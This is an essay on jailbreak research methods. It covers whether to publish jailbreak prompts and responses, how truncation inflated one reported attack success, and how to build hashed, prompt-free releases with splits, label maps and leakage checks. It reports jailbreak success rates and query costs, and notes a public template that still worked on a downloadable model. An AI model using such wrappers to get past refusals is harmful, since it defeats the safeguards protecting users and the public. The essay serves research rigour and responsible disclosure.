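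The missing text was the end of the original response. The 2023 paper had cut it off, so readers saw an alarming opening but couldn't check whether anything harmful followed. Souly and colleagues list this paper among those that count a reply as a success if it doesn't explicitly refuse. By that standard, their own three replies would also be successes. So the dispute is mainly about how to judge replies. If Yong and colleagues had published the full response, readers could have settled it for this example without querying GPT-4.

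The full original reply might have been more useful than the new ones, since GPT-4 can answer the same prompt differently even at temperature zero. Souly and colleagues describe this as one example and don't report a new figure to replace the 43%, but they found similar problems with several other attacks. When they later tested 37 methods with a judge that scores how specific and convincing an answer is, many that had reportedly succeeded almost every time scored below 0.2 out of 1.

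Cutting a response after an alarming first line can make the attack look stronger than the full response would, and authors can easily do this without meaning to mislead. Authors who cut a response for safety should therefore say how much they removed and have someone else judge the full text first.

### The dispute over publishing

Chao and colleagues built JailbreakBench partly because many papers had withheld their prompts. They shared its prompts, responses and results with leading AI companies before making them public, and gave three reasons for publishing them.

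One argument for publishing the prompts is that the code for most attacks is already public, so malicious users can make such prompts themselves. This is convincing for attacks that need few queries. One method in the comparison needed an average of 34 queries per request on Vicuna, which almost anyone could run. The argument is less convincing for the attack that needed 256,000 queries, because a published prompt saves an attacker the same work that it saves someone checking the results.

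They also argue that most of the information in the responses is available through a search engine, because LLMs learn from web data. Whether that is true depends on the requests. Souly and colleagues chose only requests for which a non-expert with internet access could write a top-scoring answer within an hour, so that other researchers could publish their models' responses. They also avoided requests involving details of torture, murder or sexual abuse, which authors might hesitate to print.

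The rule works well for general tests of jailbreaks, but it excludes the most dangerous subjects by design. Russinovich needed hazardous procedures because he wanted to know whether a model could give them correctly. He also could not make the answers safe to publish by introducing a mistake. When he had 1,408 deliberately falsified answers checked, 8.8% were judged potentially more hazardous because of the change. A falsified procedure may still injure someone when it fails, and it can contain many correct steps.

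The remaining reason is that developers can train models to resist the published prompts. Within two months of the first release, Chao and colleagues could list several papers in which other researchers had used the prompts, the requests or the instructions for the judge. This shows demand for the archive, but not that any model became safer.

One argument for withholding harmful text is that nobody can take back a published file. People the authors would never have approved may use a working wrapper for requests the authors never tested. Chu and colleagues call benchmark repositories "unguarded attack resources" when the repositories post successful jailbreak responses without a warning or access control.

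Their complaint has two parts. A warning and rules for use don't make results harder to check, so there is little excuse for omitting them. Access control does, because a checker needs approval to get the files, and some people will give up or never hear back. That restriction seems excessive for the responses in JailbreakBench, which mostly repeat information that is easy to find, but it seems justified for Russinovich's procedures.

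Supporters of openness also reply that old prompts become less effective as models change. Chao and colleagues tested the most popular template from a site for sharing jailbreaks. It worked for 90% of requests on Vicuna and for none on Llama 2, GPT-3.5 or GPT-4. They suspect that OpenAI had blocked it because it was well known. That could explain why it failed on the two GPT models, but not why it failed on Llama 2, which Meta made.

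Sharing prompts with companies in advance reduces the risk mainly for hosted models, which a provider can protect after a warning. In the same test, the template still worked on Vicuna, and nobody can update the copies of Vicuna that people have already downloaded. A weakness in a downloadable model lasts as long as people use that version.

Old wrappers can also become more dangerous as models get more capable. GPT-4's instructions for a bomb were harmless because they were vague. If the same prompt got past a more capable model's refusals, the answer might be useful, but the stored GPT-4 response would still be vague. This is another reason to treat wrappers more cautiously than responses, and to review decisions about wrappers when new models appear.

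### Choosing a level for each text

Authors can usually publish their requests. Most state a harmful goal without explaining how to achieve it, and someone with that goal hardly needs a dataset to express it. Exceptions include requests that contain private data and long requests that give part of a dangerous procedure.

For responses, the one-hour rule is a sensible starting point. If a non-expert could find the same information in an hour, withholding the response mainly prevents others from judging it again. If the response would help with something hard to look up, gated access is better than deletion because at least a few outsiders can still apply another judge. Authors who haven't started their experiment can do better by choosing requests with publishable answers wherever the research question permits.

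Wrappers need the most care. A wrapper that only works on old hosted models is a good candidate for publication, especially if others have already published it. If it works on current models, the authors can tell the providers first and restrict access to the wrapper in the meantime. Downloadable models are harder, since waiting for a fix doesn't help people who keep using the old version. For these models, the authors have to weigh how capable the model is and whether equally good attacks are already public.

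Authors can make a restricted release more open later, as long as they keep the original text and someone is responsible for revisiting the decision. HarmBench, another public test of jailbreaks, released its attack prompts after the first version of its paper. Authors who do this should update the paper and the repository page, because readers may otherwise miss the new files. Chao and colleagues initially wrote that HarmBench had released no such prompts and later had to correct their paper.

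## Building a release without the harmful text

Authors who withhold their prompts can still publish almost everything else about each one, including its origin, its label, its detector score and the judge's rating of the model's reply. In a hypothetical study, researchers collect 8,000 prompts, train a detector of harmful prompts on 6,000 of them, tune it on 1,000 and test it on the last 1,000. Of the test prompts, 600 come from one public dataset (source A) and 400 from another (source B). The researchers also send each test prompt to a target model, and a judge rates the reply from 1 (harmless) to 5 (fully harmful).

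Their release has seven plain-text files and contains no prompts or replies.

### The list of items

The file `items.csv` has one row for each of the 8,000 prompts. The examples here use invented, shortened hashes and commit numbers.

| item_id | source | revision | source_id | field | source_label | text_sha256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| d-0001 | A | 7be41c0 | 4812 | prompt | 2 | 3fa9c1… |
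| d-0002 | A | 7be41c0 | 4977 | prompt | 1 | c07e52… |
| d-0601 | B | 19d0f3a | q-1177 | text | 0 | 88b14d… |

The `item_id` is a meaningless serial number, because a descriptive name would reveal some of the content the authors removed. The `revision` is the commit hash of the version they downloaded, and the `source_id` is the item's identifier in the source dataset. A row number is a poor substitute for the `source_id` because it changes when someone inserts a row above the item.

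The `field` column is needed when a record contains several texts, because the record number alone would not show which text a score belongs to. For example, Kadadekar (2026), in *A Safe Prototype Is Not a Safety Direction*, tested whether a program can recognise safe replies by how closely they resemble the average of known safe ones. Each record in one of the datasets, PKU-SafeRLHF, contains a prompt and two replies, so 82,118 records yielded 164,236 replies.

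The last column is a SHA-256 hash of the prompt. Researchers have to document exactly which characters they hashed, since even a different line ending or a different way of storing an "é" changes the hash.

Publishing two hashes per prompt, one of the exact text and one of a normalised version, solves most of the problem of identifying prompts left out of a release. Kadadekar normalised prompts by converting equivalent characters to one form, ignoring capitals, and trimming and merging spaces. If only the normalised hash matches, the reader has found the right prompt with different formatting. That may not be good enough for a rerun, because spaces and capitals change the model's input. Neither hash keeps a prompt secret from someone who can guess its wording.

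### Split assignments

The file `splits.csv` is the split assignment.

| item_id | group_id | split |
|---|---|---|
| d-0001 | g-0417 | test |
| d-0002 | g-0417 | test |
| d-0601 | g-0932 | test |
| d-1001 | g-1205 | train |

A paper may instead give a ratio and a random seed, such as "80/20, seed 42". The seed fixes which positions in the list the program picks, but not which prompts are in those positions. Suppose a dataset has five rows, ordered a to e, and the seed selects positions 3 and 1 for testing. The test set is then c and a. If the next version of the dataset swaps the first two rows, the same seed selects c and b. Adding a row, filtering the data before the split or using another version of the shuffling code can also change the result.

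Kadadekar used a rule that avoids most of these problems. The program adds a fixed piece of text, called a salt, to each normalised prompt and hashes the two together. The hash determines whether the prompt goes to training (70% of prompts), validation (15%) or testing (15%). For example, a program can read the hash as a number between 0 and 1 and send every prompt below 0.70 to training. Each prompt's split depends only on its own text and the salt, so adding, removing or reordering other rows doesn't change it. All replies to the same prompt also go into the same split.

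Assigning prompts to splits by hash has limits. Correcting a typo changes a prompt's hash and may move it to another split, and two rewordings of the same request have unrelated hashes. If an upstream owner replaces many prompts with the same placeholder, the rule treats them all as one prompt. Publishing the split assignment avoids these problems, and authors who use a hash rule can easily do this as well.

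Readers can learn little about a study's test split from the dataset's name. Alderete and colleagues and Kadadekar both tested on Aegis 2.0, a public safety dataset of 33,416 rows, and both could truthfully report results "on the Aegis 2.0 test data". But Alderete and colleagues kept the official test set, cleaned it and classified the remaining 1,709 prompts, while Kadadekar pooled the official parts, split them again and classified 948 replies.

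### Keeping near-duplicates together

Rewordings of a prompt belong in the same split, as in Shire and Kim's data, so that a detector can't pass the test by recognising near-copies of prompts it was trained on. In the example, d-0001 and d-0002 reword the same request, so they share the group g-0417, and the authors assigned the whole group to the test set.

The authors group the texts by comparing them all with one another, linking any two that are similar enough, and putting all texts connected by a chain of links into one group. They should publish the similarity measure and the cut-off, since nobody can repeat this step without the text.

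Jailbreak prompts are harder to group because each combines a request with a wrapper. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (Chang, Kuo and colleagues, 2026) used 1,212 HarmBench prompts that combine 300 requests with 91 wrappers. Each wrapper appears in about 13 prompts and each request in about four. In a detector study, linking prompts that share either part would probably join nearly all 1,212 into one group, leaving nothing to split.

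One solution is to split the list of requests and the list of wrappers in half, train the detector on prompts that combine the first halves, and test it on prompts that combine the second halves. If the combinations are evenly spread, this gives about 300 prompts for training and 300 for testing, and leaves out the other 600, which mix the halves. Authors who find that too wasteful can split by request alone, but should then claim only that the detector works on new requests in familiar wrappers. Either way, the item list needs a column for the request and one for the wrapper.

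Guo, Shi and colleagues (2026) chose much larger groups in *MECHAUDIT-40*. They tested a detector that reads a model's internal activity on 40 types of attack, sorted into eight categories. When they left one type out of training at a time, the detector caught 81.1% of the attacks of that type. When they left out a whole category, it caught 78.1%. It raised false alarms on about 0.7% of harmless inputs in both tests. The second result is stronger evidence that the detector can handle unfamiliar attacks, and readers can use the split assignment to confirm that the category was absent from training.

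When a study trains a new detector for each group it leaves out, a single `split` column is not enough. The file needs a `fold` column that gives the round in which each item was in the test set. The item's score from that round, recorded in the predictions file, is called an out-of-fold prediction because the detector did not train on that item's group. If authors accidentally publish a score from another round, the detector may have trained on the item, and readers could not detect the mistake from the score alone.

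### What leaked test items do to a score

Evertz and colleagues measured the effect of overlap by leaking test data on purpose. They took three public datasets of program functions labelled as vulnerable or not, and split each into 60% for training, 20% for validation and 20% for testing. On each dataset, they trained the code model CodeT5+ once without a leak, then five more times with 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% or all of the test functions added to the training data. They scored each model by F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of vulnerable functions the model finds with the share of its alarms that are right.

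F1 rose by about 0.08 to 0.11 when 20% of the test data was leaked into training, and it kept rising almost linearly as the leak grew. The models trained on leaked data also had more training data than the baseline, but at the 20% level the extra data was only 4% of the dataset, so most of the gain probably came from recognising test functions.

A simple formula shows why the line is nearly straight. If a share L of the test items has leaked, and the model is right on a share m of those and a share a of the others, then

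measured accuracy = (1 − L) × a + L × m

so the leak adds L × (m − a). A gain of 0.1 at L = 0.2 means that the model does better on leaked items by 0.5. F1 is not a plain average over items, so the formula is only approximate here. It does show that leakage flatters weak models most, because they have the most to gain from memory. Evertz and colleagues present the experiment as an illustration rather than a general estimate, and a detector of harmful prompts may memorise more or less than CodeT5+ did.

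Overlap also occurs by accident. Alderete and colleagues found that 219 of the 1,964 official test rows in Aegis 2.0 have a prompt that also appears in the training data. A study that used the official split unchanged would therefore have leaked 11% of its test set. The effect on its score is hard to predict, because 34 of the 219 prompts have a different label in the training data. A detector that had memorised the training labels would get those 34 wrong and the other 185 right, scoring 84% on the overlapping rows. That would raise a poor detector's overall score but hardly change a good one's.

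Even when no prompt appears in both the training and test sets, a few identical replies can. Kadadekar found 2, 8 and 7 such replies in the test sets of three datasets, and removing them changed the AUC by at most 0.0036. Chang and colleagues applied a stricter rule, dropping every benchmark prompt that shared a distinctive eight-token sequence with their safety training data.

A test can be unfair even when the split has no overlap. Kadadekar used only the prompts to predict whether replies were safe. On PKU-SafeRLHF, this reached an AUC of 0.741 to 0.831 because some prompts tend to get unsafe replies. When every test prompt came with one safe and one unsafe reply, the AUC was exactly 0.5. A release should therefore identify such pairs so that readers can repeat the stricter test.

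A split assignment can't show whether a model's original training data included the test set. Evertz and colleagues looked for signs of this by giving seven models the first half of each of 100 code-change descriptions and 100 functions from one of their datasets and asking for the rest. None of the models produced even a loose match. That is reassuring about this dataset, although a model can learn from a text without being able to recite it.

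### Label maps

Source A rates its prompts 0 (benign), 1 (borderline) or 2 (harmful). Source B's `is_safe` column uses 1 for safe and 0 for unsafe. The label map, `label_map.csv`, translates the labels of a source dataset or judge into the labels used in the analysis.

| origin | column | value | analysis_label |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | severity | 0 | benign |
| A | severity | 1 | harmful |
| A | severity | 2 | harmful |
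| B | is_safe | 0 | harmful |
| B | is_safe | 1 | benign |
| judge J | score | 3 | not harmful |
| judge J | score | 4 | harmful |

The same code has opposite meanings in the two sources. Suppose the detector is right on 497 of the 600 test prompts from A and 353 of the 400 from B, for an accuracy of 85.0%. A reader who assumed that 0 means benign everywhere would reverse every label in B. The detector would seem to be right on only 47 prompts from B, for an overall accuracy of 54.4%. The reader might report a failed reproduction even though the detector's scores are identical.

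The `column` entry prevents another mix-up, because a dataset can have several sets of labels. Aegis 2.0 labels both prompts and replies. Alderete and colleagues used the prompt labels and Kadadekar used the reply labels, so the same row may correctly be marked "unsafe" in one study and "safe" in the other.

The authors of the invented study merged "borderline" with "harmful". Of the 90 borderline test prompts, the detector flagged 36. The results depend on where those 90 go:

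| Treatment of "borderline" | Harmful prompts flagged | Benign prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as harmful | 401 of 530 (75.7%) | 21 of 470 (4.5%) |
| Counted as benign | 365 of 440 (83.0%) | 57 of 560 (10.2%) |
| Left out | 365 of 440 (83.0%) | 21 of 470 (4.5%) |

Leaving out the class gives the best figure in both columns because it removes the hardest cases. Readers should therefore check how many items a study dropped and how its sources labelled them.

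An audit in *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (Park, Park and colleagues, 2026) shows how large the effect can be. Two of the researchers labelled 240 model replies by hand. After settling their disagreements, they classed 74 replies as safe, 108 as ambiguous or partly harmful, and 58 as harmful.

| Treatment of the 108 ambiguous replies | Harmful share |
|---|---|
| Counted as not harmful | 58 of 240 (24%) |
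| Left out | 58 of 132 (44%) |
| Counted as harmful | 166 of 240 (69%) |

None of these percentages is an attack success rate. Park and colleagues deliberately chose many replies on which automatic judges had disagreed, which probably explains why so many were ambiguous. They use the 24% mapping to calculate how often the two raters agreed on what was harmful. They leave out the ambiguous replies when they compare automatic judges with the human labels. They never count ambiguous replies as harmful, so the 69% is only what another team could get from the same labels if it did.

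The mapping also affects how reliable the labels look. With three classes, the raters initially agreed on 193 of the 240 replies (80%). With ambiguous and safe replies merged, they agreed on 213 (89%), because 20 of their disagreements were between those two labels. Llama Guard 3 matched the human label on 102 of the 132 clear cases (77%), but this figure leaves out the 45% of replies that people found hardest to classify. Authors should therefore publish labels as the raters or judges gave them and do any merging in the label map, because readers can't recover the original three classes from merged labels.

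The judge's rows in the map record the lowest score that counts as a successful attack. Suppose that, of the replies to 530 harmful test prompts, the judge scored 37 a 4 and 53 a 5. The attack success rate is then 17.0% if a 4 counts as success and 10.0% if only a 5 does. The rate also depends on whether "borderline" prompts count as harmful, because there are 530 harmful prompts if they do and 440 if they don't.

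The map should also define its labels, as Chang and colleagues' study shows. They measure how often models "break" on a jailbreak prompt, meaning that they don't refuse. A rambling, useless reply counts as a break if it is coherent, though a judge of harmfulness would probably rate it harmless. This definition suits a study of refusals, but the resulting rates aren't comparable with rates of harmful replies.

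### Scores, verdicts and settings

The file `predictions.csv` contains the detector's scores for the validation and test prompts.

| item_id | score | flagged |
|---|---|---|
| d-0001 | 0.91 | 1 |
| d-0002 | 0.34 | 0 |
| d-0601 | 0.72 | 1 |

The release includes the validation scores used to choose the threshold, so a reader can derive the threshold again instead of taking it on trust. The judge's verdicts go in a separate file, `judge.csv`, so someone who later applies another judge can add rows without changing the detector's scores.

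| item_id | judge | score | status |
|---|---|---|---|
| d-0001 | J | 2 | ok |
| d-0002 | J | 5 | ok |
| d-0601 | J | | blocked |

Programs should combine these files by identifier, never by row position, because a small shift between two files can otherwise go unnoticed, as it did when Luo and colleagues resumed their interrupted run. Guo and colleagues use content hashes to link each attack prompt to the judge's verdict and the record of the model's internal activity, and they drop any record without a match.

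An empty score needs a `status` because "no verdict" and "not harmful" are different results. Chang and colleagues had 3,212 jailbreak prompts, but for one of them a model gave no coherent reply in 20 attempts. They left that prompt out of analyses that need a result from every model. If they had stored a zero, readers would have concluded that the model always refused it.

Missing or invalid cases also affect the denominator. Guo and colleagues judged 38,500 runs on the model Qwen3-4B, of which 34,356 were valid tests of an attack, and 13,546 of the attacks succeeded. They divide by the valid runs and report a success rate of 39.4%. Dividing by all judged runs would give 35.2%. They divide refusals by all judged runs, so two percentages in the same row of their results have different denominators. Readers can see the difference because the paper gives the counts as well as the percentages.

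The invented study records such rules in `config.yaml`, together with the model details from its run log.

| Setting | Value |
|---|---|
| Detector | Repository, commit, training seed |
| Threshold | 0.62, the lowest value that flags at most 5% of benign validation prompts |
| Target model | Repository, commit, temperature 0, at most 512 tokens |
| Judge | Repository, commit, hash of its instructions; receives the prompt and the reply |
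| Blocked replies | Stay in the total, count as not harmful |
| Near-duplicates | Similarity measure and cut-off |
| Hashes | SHA-256 of the exact text, in UTF-8 encoding |

The manifest lists the other six files.

| file | rows | sha256 |
|---|---|---|
| items.csv | 8,000 | 51d7e0… |
| splits.csv | 8,000 | e92b36… |
| label_map.csv | 10 | 0c44fa… |
| predictions.csv | 2,000 | a8170b… |
| judge.csv | 1,000 | 6fe3d9… |
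| config.yaml | | 27b5c8… |

A manifest can't contain its own hash, because adding the hash would change the file. Researchers can print the hash in the paper instead, where they can't quietly replace it. The printed hash protects the whole package, because if any of the six files changed, it would no longer match the manifest, and an edited manifest would no longer match the printed hash.

Park and colleagues leave the prompts, replies, judges' raw output and local folder names out of their tables for individual samples, but keep the measurements and labels readers need to recompute the main results. The benchmark's prompts are already public under an open licence, so they can supply these in separate files. Readers can therefore run the models again, but they can't check the judges' classifications of the original replies.

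Chang and colleagues' main result can be calculated from labels, without any of the text. They trained 150 small models and collected 20 replies from each to every prompt, including more than nine million replies to jailbreak prompts. They release the code, the weights of their safety-trained models and the judge's labels for each prompt. The main result concerns which prompts break which models. Two models' rates for individual prompts had a correlation of 0.984 when the models came from the same initial training run, and 0.811 when they came from separate runs on the same data. Calculating these correlations requires a rate for every prompt and model. Totals for each model would not be enough, because two models can break equally often on different prompts.

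The prompts came from seven public collections, so each label needs the collection's name as well as the item's identifier.

### Rebuilding the dataset from identifiers

To rerun the invented study, a reader first checks the six files against the manifest. A short program then goes through `items.csv`, fetches each prompt by its `revision`, `source_id` and `field`, checks its hash, and adds the split and the translated label.

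Websites that keep a history of every dataset make this fairly safe. A pinned revision still leads to the old version after the owner has edited or reordered the current one. It fails if the owner deletes the dataset or the site doesn't keep old versions. Suppose the reader can only get the current version of source B:

| What happened to source B | What the reader gets from identifiers | How the release helps |
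|---|---|---|
| Someone edited some prompts | New prompts with the scores of the old ones | The hashes show which rows changed |
| Someone reordered the rows | The right prompts if the release uses the source's own identifiers, mostly wrong ones if it uses row numbers | The hashes fail, but a search of the whole dataset for each hash finds the prompts again |
| The owner replaced prompts with a placeholder | Rows that exist but contain no usable prompt | The hashes fail |
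| Someone corrected labels | The right prompts with new labels | The hashes still match, but `source_label` shows the old label |
| The owner withdrew the dataset | Nothing | The hashes can confirm that an old copy is genuine |

If a release has row numbers but no hashes, reordering is the case most likely to mislead a reader. The program finds a prompt for every row and runs without an error, but most prompts have another prompt's label. The detector's results on source B would look close to random, and the reader would have no reason to suspect the dataset.

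Alderete and colleagues found 990 rows in Aegis 2.0 where placeholders had replaced redacted prompts, 36 of them in the official test set. A program that checks only whether a record exists would wrongly count all 990 prompts as present.

After the check, the reader should report how many items matched. Suppose 371 of the 400 test prompts from source B are unchanged, 17 have new wording and 12 are gone. With the 600 prompts from source A, the reader can rerun 971 of the 1,000 and compare the results with the scores for the same items in `predictions.csv`.

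Kadadekar's release depends on rebuilding much more than the invented one does. It contains code, summary results, manifests of the source files and a hash of each dataset's rows in order, but no prompts, replies or scores for individual items. A matching hash confirms that the reader has every row in the right place, but a mismatch doesn't show which rows are different, missing or out of order. Hashes for individual items would show that, so a careful release includes both kinds.

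To check one of Kadadekar's AUC values, a reader has to download the dataset, repeat the filtering and splitting, and run a model on the replies. The study makes this easier by pinning every dataset and model to a revision and using scripts that stop with an error if a main result differs from the published value. The study needed only a laptop's graphics processor, but the time required is less clear. Kadadekar did not completely log the time for the first processing of the texts or for exploratory runs, and lists this as a limitation.

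A file with a score for each of the 6,302 replies in the main test sets would be small and contain no harmful text. Without that file, nobody could recompute the results for a dataset after its owner had withdrawn it. In the invented study, losing source B would prevent a rerun on 400 test prompts, but readers could still recompute every published figure from the stored scores and labels.

Authors can also prepare for a withdrawal by keeping a private copy of the exact source files, like the researchers who supplied Wang and colleagues with missing skills. Even if authors don't have permission to publish the copy, they can use it to answer questions and to compare hashes with another researcher who has an old copy.

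## Checking what a sanitised release can prove

Suppose a new version of the invented study uses an improved detector and includes new predictions for the same 1,000 test prompts. It reports an accuracy of 92.4%, with 94% on source A and 90% on source B. Anyone with the release can check these figures in a few minutes without a GPU or access to the prompts.

### Recomputing the accuracy

The checker combines the predictions with the translated labels and counts the prompts on which they agree.

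| Source | Test prompts | Correct | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 600 | 564 | 94.0% |
| B | 400 | 360 | 90.0% |
| Both | 1,000 | 924 | 92.4% |

Averaging the two percentages would give 92.0%, which is wrong because source A supplies more of the prompts. The usual formula for a 95% interval, with p = 0.924 and n = 1,000, gives

standard error = √(p × (1 − p) / n) = √(0.924 × 0.076 / 1,000) ≈ 0.0084

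interval = 0.924 ± 1.96 × 0.0084, or about 90.8% to 94.0%

The formula assumes that the prompts are independent, but rewordings of the same request are not. If the 1,000 prompts were 500 pairs of rewordings, and the detector always got both prompts in a pair right or both wrong, they would carry only as much information as 500 prompts, and the interval would widen to about 90.1% to 94.7%. Grouping can have a much larger effect. Luo and colleagues report 23 results for different models, attacks and judges, all based on one pool of 200 requests. They estimate that these are equivalent to about 2.5 independent results, so they did not treat the number that agreed in direction as a statistical test. In another of their checks, allowing for shared source prompts narrowed the interval by 6%. A checker can use the group numbers in the split assignment to calculate the effect instead of guessing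 it.

Now suppose that the label map has source B's labels the wrong way round. The detector's 360 correct answers on B become wrong and its 40 wrong answers become correct:

(564 + 40) / 1,000 = 60.4%

A checker who gets 60.4% should measure accuracy on each source separately. Accuracy is still 94% on A but only 10% on B. A detector that had learned nothing would be right about half the time on a balanced set, so the 10% on B suggests that this detector separates the classes well and that someone has swapped the class names.

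A result below chance does not prove a labelling error, though. When Luo and colleagues tested their detector on prompts machine-translated into Japanese, the AUC was 0.228, where 0.5 is chance. They attribute this to the translations, which resembled one another 2.4 times as much as the English originals did.

The error is more worrying if the detector was also trained on the reversed labels. The detector would have learned them and might still score 90% on B, in which case the recomputed accuracy would match the paper exactly. To find the error, someone would have to compare the label map with source B's own documentation or read some of the prompts.

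The last check concerns overlap. Suppose 40 test prompts share a group number with training prompts, and the detector got all 40 right. Without them, the accuracy is

(924 − 40) / (1,000 − 40) = 884 / 960 = 92.1%

The 0.3-point drop is small compared with the interval, so this overlap hardly affects the claim. If 400 prompts had overlapped and the detector had got them all right, its accuracy on the rest would have been 524 of 600, or 87.3%. Neither figure measures how the detector would have done if trained without the overlapping prompts, because that requires retraining it. The check also finds only the near-duplicates that the authors' grouping caught.

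### What a match leaves open

Someone could type 1,000 invented scores into a spreadsheet, adjust them until the accuracy came to 92.4%, and publish the file with a manifest. It would pass every check above. Honest authors can also publish a consistent file that is wrong. These questions remain open after a perfect recomputation:

| Question | Why the files cannot settle it | What would help |
|---|---|---|
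| Did the outputs come from the named model? | The model's name is an entry that the authors typed or their program wrote | Rerunning a random sample |
| Are the labels right? | The files contain labels without the prompts they describe | People reading a sample of prompts |
| Was the judge fair? | The files contain verdicts without the replies | Human labels and a second judge for the same replies |
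| Does the result hold on another model? | All the outputs come from one target model | A replication |

Rerunning a random sample of prompts can expose invented scores with little compute. If a share f of the scores is invented and a checker reruns n prompts, the chance that the sample includes at least one invented score is about 1 − (1 − f)^n. With 5% of the scores invented, 60 prompts give a 95% chance. This works for a detector that gives the same prompt nearly the same score every time, provided the invented scores differ noticeably from the real ones. It works poorly for a chatbot's replies, which can change between honest runs.

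Labels are harder to check. If two rows have the same hash but different labels, at least one label is questionable, but readers can't tell which without the text.

Luo and colleagues provide the clearest example of an unreliable judge producing well-formatted results. They wanted to use the judge released with StrongREJECT but could not get its base model in their offline environment, so they gave the judge's scoring rules to Gemma-2-9B-it instead. Of Gemma's 1,600 outputs, 1,594 were in the right format, and the scores were consistent with one another, as the rules required. But this substitute judge failed to recognise about 30% of plain refusals. It gave a reply that declined to write a sexist email a score of 0.875 out of 1, which meant the reply counted as a successful attack.

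The totals show that this judge found 20% to 32% of harmful requests succeeded without any attack, while the other two judges found 0% to 11%. A checker could see from these figures that the judges disagreed, but would need the replies to tell which was wrong. Luo and colleagues read the replies and reported this judge's results for transparency, but excluded them from their statistical conclusions.

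### What a matching hash proves

A matching hash proves that the checker has the same file the authors hashed. It doesn't prove that a model produced the contents, or that the file describes what the authors did.

A protocol file's hash can match even if the experiment didn't follow the protocol. *Privacy Failure in Split-LLM Training, The Returned Gradient Nullifies the Decoys* (Politis and Pappas, 2026) studies a system that trains an LLM partly on a trusted machine and partly on a rented one, and mixes decoys into the data so that the cloud operator can't tell which rows are real. The protocol file, fixed in advance, says that whole documents would be held out for testing. But the program that was run cut one long stream of text into blocks and used the earlier blocks for training and the later ones for testing, so parts of the same document could end up in both sets. Politis and Pappas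 disclose this mismatch, which a hash check on the unchanged protocol file would not detect, and limit their claims accordingly.

A hash is more informative when a checker can get the file from an independent source. Politis and Pappas also print hashes for the model weights and the text corpus, which are both publicly available, so a checker can download them and confirm that they are the versions named in the paper. A checker cannot use the hash of a private log until Politis and Pappas share the log. Even then, a match shows only that they have not changed the log since hashing it.

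### What authors claim for their releases

A good release statement specifies which results an outsider can recompute and which the paper only describes. Luo and colleagues do this in an appendix. Outsiders can check their tables, but experiments that need withheld material are only "documented at the protocol level". The team withholds prompts, replies, model weights, saved states of the attacks and private records of how the jobs ran. They also acknowledge that the hardware records for some attack jobs are less detailed.

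The totals are enough to check that 27 successes in 100 attempts make 27%, but deriving the paper's main result, an AUC of 0.220, requires the score and verdict for each prompt. An AUC depends on how individual prompts rank, so each of the 27 successful attacks must be compared with each of the 73 failed ones, which makes 27 × 73 = 1,971 pairs.

Rahman (2026), in *Evidence-State Reliability Under Controlled Degradation*, makes a similar distinction outside security research. Rahman gave a hosted model, GLM-5.2, 60 consumer-complaint cases in four versions: one clean and three with condensed, missing or conflicting evidence. Each version went through three stages, for a total of 720 calls. The release includes execution summaries, code and the random seed for the confidence intervals, but no raw prompts or replies. Rahman claims only "analysis-level reproducibility" and explicitly does not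 claim that others can replay the calls.

The call counts are easy to check. Of the 720 calls, 470 produced replies in the required format and 250 did not. Seven of the 250 have no stored row because the connection failed, which leaves 713 stored rows. The counts for the 12 combinations of version and stage add up to the same totals.

All 85 correctly formatted replies to clean cases counted as successes, while none of the 385 to degraded cases did. A reply counted as a success only if the model had marked its own judgement as valid, so the measure may reflect how the prompt told the model to treat incomplete evidence rather than how well it handled the case. Rahman acknowledges that the scoring rule may mix the effects of inadequate evidence with those of the prompt. Outsiders can reproduce these counts, but they can't investigate the cause without the prompts. Cost would not stop them,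 since the estimated bill for the whole experiment was at most $2.27.

Rahman also gives two commit hashes for the repository, one for the version used in the main analysis and one for the version that accompanied the finished manuscript. Anyone recomputing the results can use the original analysis code.

Politis and Pappas go further and say, for each result, what an outsider can derive again. In simplified form, their list is:

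| Result | What the release contains | Can an outsider derive it again? |
|---|---|---|
| Nine runs that vary the system's design and training time | Results, summary and code | Yes |
| Tests with leaks planted on purpose | Results and code | Yes |
| Main runs | Summaries; the raw predictions stay on the cluster | Only display the published values |
| Runs with and without a repair | Summaries, and hashes for 7.4 GB of withheld files | Only display the published values |
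| Second scoring program | A report on the check | No |
| Complete training log | Hashes and a manifest | No |

It is useful to distinguish deriving a value from displaying it, because a script that reads 0.92 from a file and prints it has checked nothing. However, the "yes" entries are weaker than they look. Politis and Pappas define "re-derivable" as running everything from start to finish using the release alone, but these two results start from stored summaries, so in the terms used here they can be recomputed but not rerun.

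The second scoring program matched nine main values to within a millionth of a percentage point. Readers cannot verify this match, because the team wrote the program internally and the release does not include its code or data. Politis and Pappas were more cautious with their least reproducible runs, leaving three early runs, whose code they never packaged, out of the main estimate. That estimate of the attacker's advantage over constant guessing is 0.92 percentage points, which readers can confirm by averaging the nine values printed for the other runs.

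Authors can release more when they are willing to publish the text. *Can LLMs Hack Enterprise Networks? — RCR Report* (Happe and Cito, 2026) describes the artefacts of a study that tested LLMs on a simulated company network. It separates the program that generates evidence, the logs it produced and the scripts that analyse the logs. Generating new evidence requires five virtual Windows machines, at least 48 GB of memory and access to the models. Installing the network takes two to three hours, and Happe and Cito can't supply finished copies because the trial licences for Windows expire after 180 days. One Microsoft program was already unavailable, so they removed it from the installation. The analysis runs from the stored logs without a network connection.

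This separation lets someone check the tables even if no one can rebuild the network any more. The scripts can't repeat the command error counts, which people made by hand, or the professional testers' judgements of the outcomes. But a replay tool displays each stored run as it originally appeared, so other experts can repeat those judgements.

Readers can even use the logs to correct the paper. Happe and Cito list one model as "o1-preview-2024-12-17", but it appears as "o1-2024-12-17" in the sample output from their logs. A reader who had only the paper's description might look for a snapshot under the wrong name. For checking published figures, the archived container is safer than the latest code. Happe and Cito recommend the latest code for manual installation because it has improved scripts, but those scripts may calculate some things differently.

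### Guessing a prompt from its hash

Politis and Pappas studied a system that had passed a privacy test. The test covered the data sent to the cloud, but not the training signals that the trusted machine sent back. Those signals were exactly zero for every decoy, so they revealed which rows were real in all 4,096 batches of each main run. A sanitised release can fail in the same way if researchers remove the prompts without checking what readers can infer from the remaining numbers.

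Anyone can hash a guessed prompt and see whether it matches a published hash, even though reversing SHA-256 is impractical. If the prompt comes from a public list of 520 requests, finding it takes at most 520 guesses. The HarmBench prompts described earlier combine 300 requests with 91 wrappers, which gives 27,300 possibilities. Even a template with three blanks and 1,000 likely words for each has only a billion versions, and a modern GPU can compute billions of SHA-256 hashes per second. A long prompt with original wording is safe from this kind of guessing because there are far too many plausible texts to try.

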